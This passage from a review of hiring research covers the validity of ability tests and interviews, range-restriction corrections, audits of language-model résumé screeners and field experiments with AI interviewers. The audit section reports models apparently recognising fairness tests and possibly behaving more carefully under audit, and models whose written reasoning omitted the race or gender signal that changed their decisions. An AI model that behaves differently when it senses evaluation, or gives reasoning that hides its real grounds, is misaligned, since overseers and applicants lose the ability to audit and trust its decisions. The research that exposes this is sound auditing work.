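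Kulikowski's point about people moving into suitable jobs is weaker than it looks, because applicants have also chosen jobs that suit them, and employers want to know how well a test sorts applicants. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability over time, which they attribute to rising education. Corrections based on the spread of ability in the whole working population are therefore too large. When they analysed 649 validity estimates for ability tests using the spread within occupations, the correction for range restriction was minimal in about 75% of recent cases.

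Researchers also disagree about whether predictive and concurrent studies differ in range restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, cite a 1984 meta-analysis in which the two designs produced similar correlations, and infer that both had similar range restriction. But Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023), point out that the meta-analysis divided predictive studies by whether the employer used the test scores to hire. For ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 where it used them. This pattern would be expected if using a test to hire causes most of the restriction, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

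Oh and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to treating all methods alike. Among staff, the spread of ability scores averages about 0.70 to 0.80 times that of the comparison group, while for personality traits it is above 0.90. Leaving out the correction therefore lowers the accuracy estimates for ability tests more than those for personality tests. Even the General Aptitude Test Battery data may contain some range restriction. Sackett and colleagues mention Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of the older studies, which implies that hires had 0.86 times the spread of applicants, after adjusting for the difference between applicants and the whole workforce. In the formula for direct selection, that would raise the estimate from 0.36 to about 0.41, roughly a third of the way to the old 0.51.

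The most technical objection may also be the most important. Oh and colleagues say that Sackett and colleagues understated how much indirect restriction distorts accuracy estimates by calculating it with a method called Case IV. *Revisiting Case IV*, a study of that method's errors, reports that Case IV depends on an untestable assumption that, among people with equal scores on the new test, standing on the earlier hiring method is unrelated to performance.

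Suppose a firm hires the top 30% of applicants by interview, then tries out an ability test on its staff. Among applicants, the test has a validity of 0.40 and correlates 0.50 with the interview. If the interview is related to performance only through what it shares with the test, the test's correlation with performance falls to 0.37 among staff. But it falls to 0.30 if the interview's validity is also 0.40. The spread of test scores is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at that spread would miss most of the loss in the second. Le, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, propose a method that also uses the reduced spread of performance ratings, and have tested its accuracy on simulated data.

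Kulikowski adds that the old and new figures for ability tests cover different ranges of jobs. The old figure, 0.51, was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one, 0.31, is for all jobs, and ability predicts performance better in more complex work. Sackett and colleagues chose all jobs because the figures for other methods also cover all jobs. That makes the ranking of methods fairer, but an ability test probably predicts performance better for engineers than it does across all jobs.

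Researchers also dispute how to estimate the validity of interviews. Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014), in *Moving Forward Indirectly*, put it at 0.20 for the least structured interviews and about 0.70 for the two most structured levels. They had no data on how employers had hired the staff in the concurrent studies, so they assumed that employers had screened out half of the applicants on ability and then hired a tenth of the rest by interview, or 5% overall. Sackett and colleagues reject this assumption because the range restriction in the studies that did have data was consistent with hiring about 50% of applicants.

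Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further than Sackett and colleagues and considers it dubious to use corrected validities for hiring at all. But without any correction, an employer would be judging a filter by how well it ranks people who have already been selected, which is a different task from choosing among applicants.

Applying one large correction to every study is hard to defend, and the critics have not shown that the old average of 0.51 for ability tests was right. They have given good reasons to think that 0.31 is somewhat low for the studies it covers, as should be expected from a deliberately cautious method. Newer studies give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, reports an average of 0.22 for this century. *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski,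 Cucina and colleagues (2025), supports continued use of the tests.

An employer that runs its own study can avoid much of this uncertainty. Sackett and colleagues suggest giving the test to current staff and applicants at the same time, without using the applicants' scores in hiring. The applicants' scores provide the spread missing from the staff's scores, and the employer doesn't have to wait a year for performance data.

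### What validity buys

Validity can be turned into an estimate of how much better an employer's hires will be. Under the same straight-line relation as before, average performance is validity times average score:

average performance of hires = validity × average score of hires

Scores and performance are both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants have an average score of 1.755, so hiring them raises average performance by 1.755 times the validity, compared with hiring at random. The last column below converts this gain into the number of hires who would perform better than the average applicant.

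| Validity | Gain from hiring the top 10% | Hires better than the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 50 in 100 |
| 0.19 (unstructured interview, revised) | 0.33 | 63 in 100 |
| 0.31 (ability test, revised) | 0.54 | 71 in 100 |
| 0.42 (structured interview, revised) | 0.74 | 79 in 100 |
| 0.51 (ability test or structured interview, 1998) | 0.90 | 84 in 100 |

At a validity of 0.31, scores account for only about 10% of the variation in performance, but using them still produces a worthwhile gain, especially across hundreds of hires. The dispute over the validity of ability tests matters in practice because the expected gain is 0.54 if their validity is 0.31 and 0.90 if it is 0.51.

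The gain depends just as much on how selective the employer can be. The top 30% of applicants score an average of 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.80 for the top half. Using a structured interview to pick the top half therefore raises performance by 0.34 standard deviations, about as much as using an unstructured interview to pick the top tenth. Employers with few applicants gain little even from a good filter, whereas a mediocre one can still help when there are thousands to choose from.

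These are upper limits for most employers, because the calculation assumes that the employer hires strictly in order of score and that everyone accepts. In practice, the best applicants often have other offers.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

Range corrections estimate how rejected applicants would have performed by extending the line fitted to hired applicants. Other methods use evidence about people similar to the rejected applicants, or about some of the rejected applicants themselves. These methods can also estimate how many good workers a filter rejected.

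**Weighting by similar applicants** makes each hire stand in for applicants with a similar record. Suppose 100 applicants have relevant experience and 100 don't:

| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 40 | 10 |
| Hires who do well | 30 (75%) | 4 (40%) |
| Applicants each hire stands for | 2.5 | 10 |
| Estimated applicants who would do well | 75 | 40 |

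Of the 50 hires, 34 (68%) did well. The weighted estimate is that 115 of all 200 applicants (57.5%) would have done well. To evaluate new software the same way, the employer would take the hires the software would have passed and weight them to represent all the applicants it would pass.

The method assumes that hired and rejected applicants with the same record would have done equally well. This is doubtful if recruiters noticed something that isn't in the record. The 10 inexperienced people who were hired may have been unusually impressive in person, and if so, the other 90 would do worse than estimated. Adding more information to the record helps, but data on hires can't show that the record is complete. The method also can't be used for a group the employer never hires. If nobody without a degree was hired, for example, there are no hires from that group to give extra weight to.

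**Comparing lenient and strict screeners** can account for things that recruiters notice but don't write down. It requires the employer to assign applications to screeners at random, or in an effectively random way, such as by order of arrival. Suppose two screeners get 100 applications each, and the employer hires everyone they pass. The strict screener passes 20 people, of whom 15 do well. The lenient one passes 30, of whom 19 do well. Random assignment makes the two sets of applications alike on average, so the lenient screener's 10 extra hires added 4 good workers, which means about 40% of these borderline applicants do well, compared with 75% of those the strict screener chose. A real comparison would need far more applications, since a difference of 4 workers could easily be luck.

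The employer can then check whether borderline applicants whom the software scored high do better in the job than those it scored low. If 60% of the high scorers do well and only 20% of the low scorers do, the software is detecting something that the screeners missed.

This method also assumes that the lenient screener would pass everyone the strict one would. If one screener cares about degrees and the other about experience, they choose different people, and subtracting one set of results from the other no longer isolates a borderline group. The method further assumes that screeners affect performance only by deciding who gets through. If a lenient screener also coaches new staff, the comparison becomes unreliable. Even when these assumptions hold, the results apply only to applicants on whom screeners might disagree, not to those every screener would reject. Li and colleagues used both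 weighting and differences in screeners' leniency to estimate how their algorithms' choices would have performed.

**Hiring some rejected applicants at random** requires the weakest assumptions. The employer sets aside a few jobs and fills them by lottery from the applicants its filter rejected. If 50 people hired this way start work and 15 do well, the best estimate is that 30% of all rejected applicants would have done well, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Recruiters didn't choose these people, so the estimate doesn't depend on guesses about what recruiters noticed. It is reliable only if ability has little effect on who accepts the job and stays, and if supervisors don't know which employees were chosen by lottery. A supervisor who knows that someone failed the filter may rate that person lower or help them less.

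The drawback of hiring some applicants by lottery is that the employer knowingly hires people it expects to do worse, which few would accept for surgeons or train drivers. The employer can reduce this problem by holding the lottery only among applicants just below the pass mark, but then it learns only about them. It could also offer random applicants an interview instead of a job. That costs much less, but the employer then observes success at an interview, which may differ from success at work.

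## Testing language-model screeners on constructed résumés

Researchers outside a company can test a language model on résumés they write themselves, even though they usually can't see employees' performance data or hire rejected applicants by lottery. They can make one applicant better qualified than another and see whether the model chooses that applicant. They can also change something irrelevant, such as the applicant's name or the résumé's layout, and see whether the model's choice changes.

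### Picking the better-qualified applicant

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of résumés built from 186 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met only the requirements. The model then removed one to three required qualifications to create a weaker applicant, or added one to three preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. The stronger applicant in each pair has all the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more, so the two can be ranked without deciding how much each qualification is worth.

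They also made equal pairs, by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and giving each copy a different signal of race or gender. The signal was either a name or something explicit, such as an award from a professional association for Black women. The screening model could pick one applicant or decline to choose, which gives two scores:

accuracy on unequal pairs = pairs where the model picks the stronger applicant ÷ all unequal pairs

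abstention on equal pairs = pairs where the model declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

Castleman and colleagues call these "criterion validity" and "discriminant validity", but neither is a correlation with a measure of job performance. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that never chose anyone would get 0% on criterion validity and 100% on discriminant validity.

| Model | Accuracy, one qualification apart | Accuracy, three apart | Abstention on equal pairs (software engineering) |
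|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The ranges come from using two models, Claude and Gemini, to write the résumés. All nine screening models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones probably do better, since the newer and larger models mostly did better in this test.

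Most mistakes on unequal pairs were failures to choose. For the median model, only 7% of the mistakes were choices of the weaker applicant. Failing to choose is fairly harmless if a recruiter looks at the undecided cases, but many employers want software that ranks everyone. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers started from real, anonymised résumés posted on Reddit. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%.

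The researchers made the models choose between equally qualified applicants, so an unbiased model would have chosen each group about half the time. White men were chosen least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When one applicant was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured each group at similar rates. The preference therefore seems to matter mainly when the qualifications don't settle the choice.

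The form of the answer affects how much of this a test can detect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and tried six forms of answer on four larger open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average of 72 points, compared with 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version. The intended rankings were themselves open to some dispute, since average agreement among the 15 experts who checked them was 81%.

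### The same qualifications in a different form

A screener may pick the stronger applicant only when résumés are written in one style. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 applicants, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They rewrote each résumé in four ways: with padding, as paragraphs instead of bullet points, in polished AI prose, and with the jumbled layout produced when software extracts text badly. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts.

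The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared the scores. Suppose applicant A gets 80 and applicant B gets 75 when both résumés use bullet points, but A gets 74 and B gets 76 when both use paragraphs. The decision has changed from A to B, although neither applicant's qualifications have changed.

| System | Stronger applicant scored higher | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
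| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

A flip can correct an earlier mistake, so it is not necessarily an error. Some flips are also small. A change from a tie to a slight preference counts as one, and a fifth of the comparisons were between applicants at the same level. Keyword matching looks stable largely because the rewritten résumés kept most of the key phrases, and it was poor at finding the stronger applicant.

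The six language models in this study were small, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the flip rates are not estimates for the leading commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the weakest models in the tests by Castleman and colleagues. Its 78.1% figure dropped to 62.2% when Chen and Xiao left out the formatting that the model expects around a user's message.

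Larger models have a related weakness when they compare applicants side by side. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested human recruiters by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did the same with 14 language models, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. They showed each model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

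GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs, so only the other 6% show a preference. It accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The selection rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with White-sounding names, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024. A field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

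The 13 later models showed either no clear racial gap or the opposite one, favouring Black applicants by up to 3.0 points. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. That is plausible, but only one model represents 2023, and the later models' results don't consistently follow the order of their release dates.

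Not all other audits fit this pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons, although that audit tested embeddings rather than models that give recommendations. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favored women when given Japanese résumés and instructions.

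In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for differences by race and gender in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, so a small preference remains possible. The study has enough hiring data to make a large preference unlikely under the conditions it tested.

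Removing names helps, but other details can still reveal an applicant's background. In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated nearly all of the preference for women, whereas instructions to be fair were not enough. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models résumés with no names and identical language skills. The models still identified the applicant's ethnic or cultural background about three quarters of the time from details such as community work and hobbies. But they seldom seemed to use it. Any difference in suitability scores shared by the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100.

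### Why the audits disagree

A bare test leaves out details that influence a model in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no racial gap when they gave models a résumé, a simple screening task and an instruction not to discriminate. When they kept the instruction but added Meta's name, location and culture, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Requiring the commercial models to write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

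Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large without the diversity language in Meta's description of itself, so that language was probably not the cause. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had changed the decision, so a recruiter who checked the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

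If a model accepts nearly everyone, a small preference for one group can't change many decisions. A stricter standard can put more applicants near the cutoff, where a point or two can change the decision. Employers with thousands of applications usually set a strict standard, so an audit in which most applicants pass may miss a gap that would appear in use.

Forcing a model to choose between résumés can create an apparent gap where there is little or no preference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao had models choose between otherwise identical résumés, with no ties allowed. One group's selection rate was 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal, and the gap disappeared.

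Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first gave an applicant an advantage about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger. Roy and colleagues found that being listed later helped, so auditors can't apply a standard correction for order and have to present each set of applicants in several orders.

Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Audits with identical résumés may therefore record unusually careful behaviour, but this is hard to prove because a tie is also the correct answer when the applications are identical.

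Some bias may not show up in scores. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name on a résumé changed, the facts in the summary stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. That wording could influence a recruiter who reads only the summary, even if the software doesn't rank applicants.

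### Preference for résumés written by AI

Applicants use language models too, and a screening model may favour text like its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had models write a new opening summary based on the rest of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

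After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, the larger models' estimated bias toward their own writing was 67% to 82%. Each figure is the difference between two probabilities. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it picked its own version 91% of the time and the human-written one 9% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

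Telling GPT-4o to ignore who or what had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61%. Taking a majority vote with two small models that had little such bias reduced it to 30%. The preference was weaker and less consistent when both summaries came from AI, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

The main comparison probably exaggerates the effect on real applicants, because the models saw only the two summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested cover letters with and without the applicant's CV, using 11 models to write the letters and nine to score them. On a ten-point scale, letters from the most favoured writing model scored 0.45 points above average when the scoring model saw only the letter. When it also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writing model was 0.12 points.

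Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 applicants for each job by CV alone and then added cover letters. In the worst case, the stronger 25 wrote their letters with a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker 25 used a leading model. About 1.8 of the stronger applicants lost their places because of the difference in models, and roughly two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model. The screening models mainly rewarded letters that were easy to read and closely matched the advertisement, so style seems to explain much of the preference, rather than models recognizing their own work.

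### What designed merit leaves out

A model that often prefers the weaker of two constructed applicants is a poor choice for screening. Passing the test shows much less about a model's suitability, as Castleman and colleagues acknowledge. The "better" applicant is the one who meets more of the advertisement's requirements, and nobody in these studies did the job. A model could pick that applicant every time and still predict performance badly if the requirements are poor predictors. Many advertisements, for example, ask for years of experience, which hardly predicts performance.

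The pairs also leave out the hardest part of screening, which is judging what matters in the job. Real applicants seldom have everything a rival has and something more. One may have the degree while another has managed a team. Constructed résumés are also accurate by design, whereas real applicants may exaggerate.

A language model is only one part of a hiring process. An employer might also remove names, combine the model's score with a test, or have recruiters review its choices, and any of these could shrink or enlarge a preference found by testing the model alone. Measuring the combined effect requires a trial with real applicants, such as the field experiments on AI interviews.

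## Comparing automated and human screening in real hiring

An employer that drops one filter has to use another, so it needs to know how the two compare. Software that makes many mistakes may still do better than a recruiter who skims 300 résumés in an afternoon, but even fairly good software may do worse than a well-run structured interview. The most reliable comparison is a field experiment that randomly assigns real applicants to one process or the other, so that any difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the process.

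None of the three field experiments on AI interviews (Jabarian and Henkel; Aka and colleagues; Avery and colleagues) tested software that makes hiring decisions on its own.

### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. PSG did little screening before this stage, so the interview was its main filter.

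The voice agent identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. It used the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals, and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. If a recruiter had conducted the interview, that recruiter made the decision.

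| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87.0 | 97.3 | 10.4 (±5.6) |
| Started the job | 56.3 | 66.2 | 9.9 (±4.6) |
| Still employed after a month | 46.2 | 54.2 | 8.0 (±4.2) |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The last figure is easy to misread. It counts every applicant, including the great majority who never got an offer, so it rises whenever the firm hires more people, even if they are no more likely to stay. Retention among those who started the job was:

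AI interviewer: 2,172 ÷ 2,653 = 81.9%

human interviewer: 626 ÷ 763 = 82.0%

New staff were about equally likely to stay for a month regardless of who interviewed them, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference.

Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month than those interviewed by humans (60.1% compared with 56.5%). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* misreports the 6% as applying only to people who also started work. Nearly all of the gap arose before the first day, because about 73% of the AI group who accepted went on to start, compared with 69% of the human group. The AI interviews did not identify people who would stay longer once they had started. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian treats the 6% as evidence that the AI does something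 better in the interview. That may be right, since applicants had to pass further checks and complete training before they counted as starting.

AI interviews led to about 10 more starters per 1,000 applicants, and about 8 of those 10 stayed for the month, the same share as among other staff. Unchanged retention is a good result for the AI interviewer, because the additional staff would probably have been worse than the rest if the firm had made more offers simply by lowering its standards. By this measure, the firm turned away fewer suitable people without ending up with a larger share of unsuitable ones.

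It is less clear why recruiters made more offers. Half of the AI interviews covered at least 10 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, so recruiters may have had better information. They may also have applied a different standard, because they knew who had conducted each interview. They scored AI-led interviews 2.01 out of 3 on average and their own 1.90, mostly because they gave AI-led interviews the lowest score less often. Yet applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the English test and about the same on the analytical test. Recruiters also gave interview scores less weight, and English scores more, when the AI had conducted the interview.

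Whether a new hire stays for a month reveals little about how well they work. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that only some hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. None of the measures showed a significant difference. This is some evidence that the AI interviews did no serious harm, but it is much weaker than the evidence on offers and job starts, which covers everyone in the experiment.

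The results surprised PSG's recruiters, 48% of whom had expected AI interviews to reduce retention and only 13% to increase it. Jabarian and Henkel registered the design of *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) before the experiment began, which made it harder to select favourable outcomes afterwards. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post.

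### Giving recruiters an AI interview report

Aka and colleagues tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose better finalists for technical jobs. Both experiments took place on micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the AI interviewer. In each, the hiring manager who interviewed the finalists did not know which group they came from and did not see the AI reports.

The first experiment covered four junior technical roles and used only the 1,108 applicants who had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the report on that interview and recruiters who saw only a résumé and its keyword-based score. The second experiment randomised all 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job before any interview. About three quarters entered a process that began with an AI interview, and the rest went through ordinary résumé screening.

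| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What differed | Whether recruiters saw the AI report | Whether the process included an AI interview |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, résumé screening | 29% | 34% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI interview | 46% | 54% |
| Difference in percentage points (standard error) | 17.5 (8.5) | 20.0 (11.8) |
| Approximate 95% interval | 1 to 34 | −3 to 43 |

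Although thousands of people applied, these results depend on a small number of finalists. To check how often chance alone would produce such gaps, Aka and colleagues reshuffled the finalists between groups 5,000 times. A gap at least as large as the real one appeared in 3.4% of reshuffles for the first experiment and 14.9% for the second. The first result is reasonably good evidence that the report helped, though perhaps by much less than 17.5 points. The second result is in the same direction but would be weak evidence by itself. Adjusting for finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics raises the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points.

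The first experiment is also easier to interpret, because both groups of recruiters chose from similar applicants. But each recruiter worked in only one group, so differences in skill between recruiters could account for part of the gap. In the second experiment, recruiters in the AI group had more applicants, which made it easier to find 35 strong ones. A simulation by Aka and colleagues suggests that this alone could add 4.5 points to the pass rate, although a second simulation with different assumptions showed no effect.

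The report seems to help partly by checking applicants' claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent software developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of judgements about whether the applicant had shown a skill. The developer was stricter than the AI in the few cases where they disagreed.

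Such checks should matter most where a résumé provides little other information. Aka and colleagues tested this on the platform's past records using AUC, the probability that a statistical model ranks a randomly chosen applicant who passed above one who failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI ratings raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. The records cover only applicants whom recruiters had already sent to a final interview, so the gain among all applicants could differ.

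The main weakness is that the outcome measured is another interview. The AI interviewer and the hiring manager may both reward people who talk well about programming, including some who may be mediocre programmers. Aka and colleagues have no data on how well anyone performed after being hired. Two of the four authors, Ansari and Yazdani, are also affiliated with micro1, which has an obvious interest in a favourable result. Random assignment and a hiring manager who did not know which group each applicant was in make it harder for that interest to affect the findings, but a replication by people with no ties to the platform would be useful.

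### Applicants who drop out

In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, 75% of invited applicants did not complete the AI interview. Recruiters could still have shortlisted these applicants, but they considered only people who had completed the interview.

Experience, education, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, although women were slightly more likely to do so than men. Five months later, the researchers looked up some of the applicants on LinkedIn. Of those who had completed the AI interview but failed it, 21% listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. Aka and colleagues suggest that completing the interview is partly a sign of how actively someone is looking for work. An employer may value that, but it doesn't show that the person would do the job well. Someone with a demanding job or small children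 may also struggle to find 40 minutes for the interview.

Much of what employers save with AI interviews comes from shifting work to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' time from 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours being interviewed, or 53 hours for each hour the employer saved. AI interviews can also add work for recruiters. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review notes from AI-led interviews as from human-led ones.

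Avery and colleagues investigated whether applicants object to the AI or to the interview format. In 2024 they advertised three real US technology jobs and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. One group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Another had to arrange a live interview on Zoom. A third had to record answers to five questions on audio or video, with no interviewer present, and learned in advance whether software or people would assess the recording.

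| | Click a link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants assigned | 667 | 94 | 2,535 |
| Completed the step | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Completed the step, among those with a degree | 87% | 67% | 41% |

The drop from 85% to 40% exaggerates the problem with recorded interviews, since clicking a link takes almost no effort. A fairer comparison is with the live interview, where 68% took part, though that figure has a margin of error of about 9 points because it is based on only 94 people. Recording answers without an interviewer clearly put many people off. Whether applicants expected software or a person to assess them mattered much less. Those who expected software were 3 points less likely to finish, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for video rather than audio reduced completion by 6 points.

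The table shows that graduates dropped out at much the same rate as everyone else, which suggests that employers were not losing only the weakest applicants. Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Avery and colleagues found no similar gap by race. To learn why people dropped out, they described the jobs to 606 people in relevant occupations. The answers suggested that people expected more competition when the interview was recorded, because inviting many applicants costs employers little, and that they also thought the process less fair.

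### Applicants who choose the AI

In the Philippine experiment, by contrast, Jabarian and Henkel report that 78% of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one picked the AI voice agent. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% among those who had come to a recruitment centre in person.

The two findings are compatible. The voice agent held a conversation and asked follow-up questions, whereas the applicants in the US study talked to a recording. The Philippine applicants were also choosing between two kinds of interview and could not skip the interview. Convenience probably influenced them too, since the AI was available immediately and recruiters were not. Anyone who applied online and took too long to choose got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. This call may have nudged some people towards the AI interview.

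Among applicants the firm assigned to the AI, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and technical faults affected another 7%. Applicants who received an offer after an AI interview accepted it about as often as those interviewed by a recruiter. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, those interviewed by the AI rated the conversation as less natural, but a smaller share reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). The figure for human interviewers is based on about two dozen complaints.

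People who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a recruiter, by 0.23 points out of 6 in English and 2.2 out of 100 in analytical skills, so the choice gives some information about ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment to work out who gains when applicants can choose. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants benefit because each picks the interview that makes them look best, and the employer hires more people who are a poor match. If the employer takes the choice into account, it hires more accurately, stronger applicants gain, and weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Weaker applicants still lose in the version of the model where everyone knows that the choice counts. The model's results come from simulated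 behaviour because PSG's recruiters mostly could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been given it.

### When software and recruiters assess the same interviews

Software and people often reach different judgements about the same applicant. Zhao and Wei describe a study in which GPT-4 and recruiters rated the same real résumés, and their ratings showed only limited agreement. To learn which ratings are more accurate, researchers also need to follow what happens to the applicants.

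Avery and colleagues compared automated and human screening using 1,019 completed interviews from their experiment. A commercial tool scored the transcripts without access to the applicant's voice, face or résumé. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring guide. A year later, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and recorded whether they had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior their latest position was.

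The software's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting these outcomes. This may be partly because the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, the first answer influenced how they scored later ones, and they used a narrower range of scores, which makes applicants harder to tell apart.

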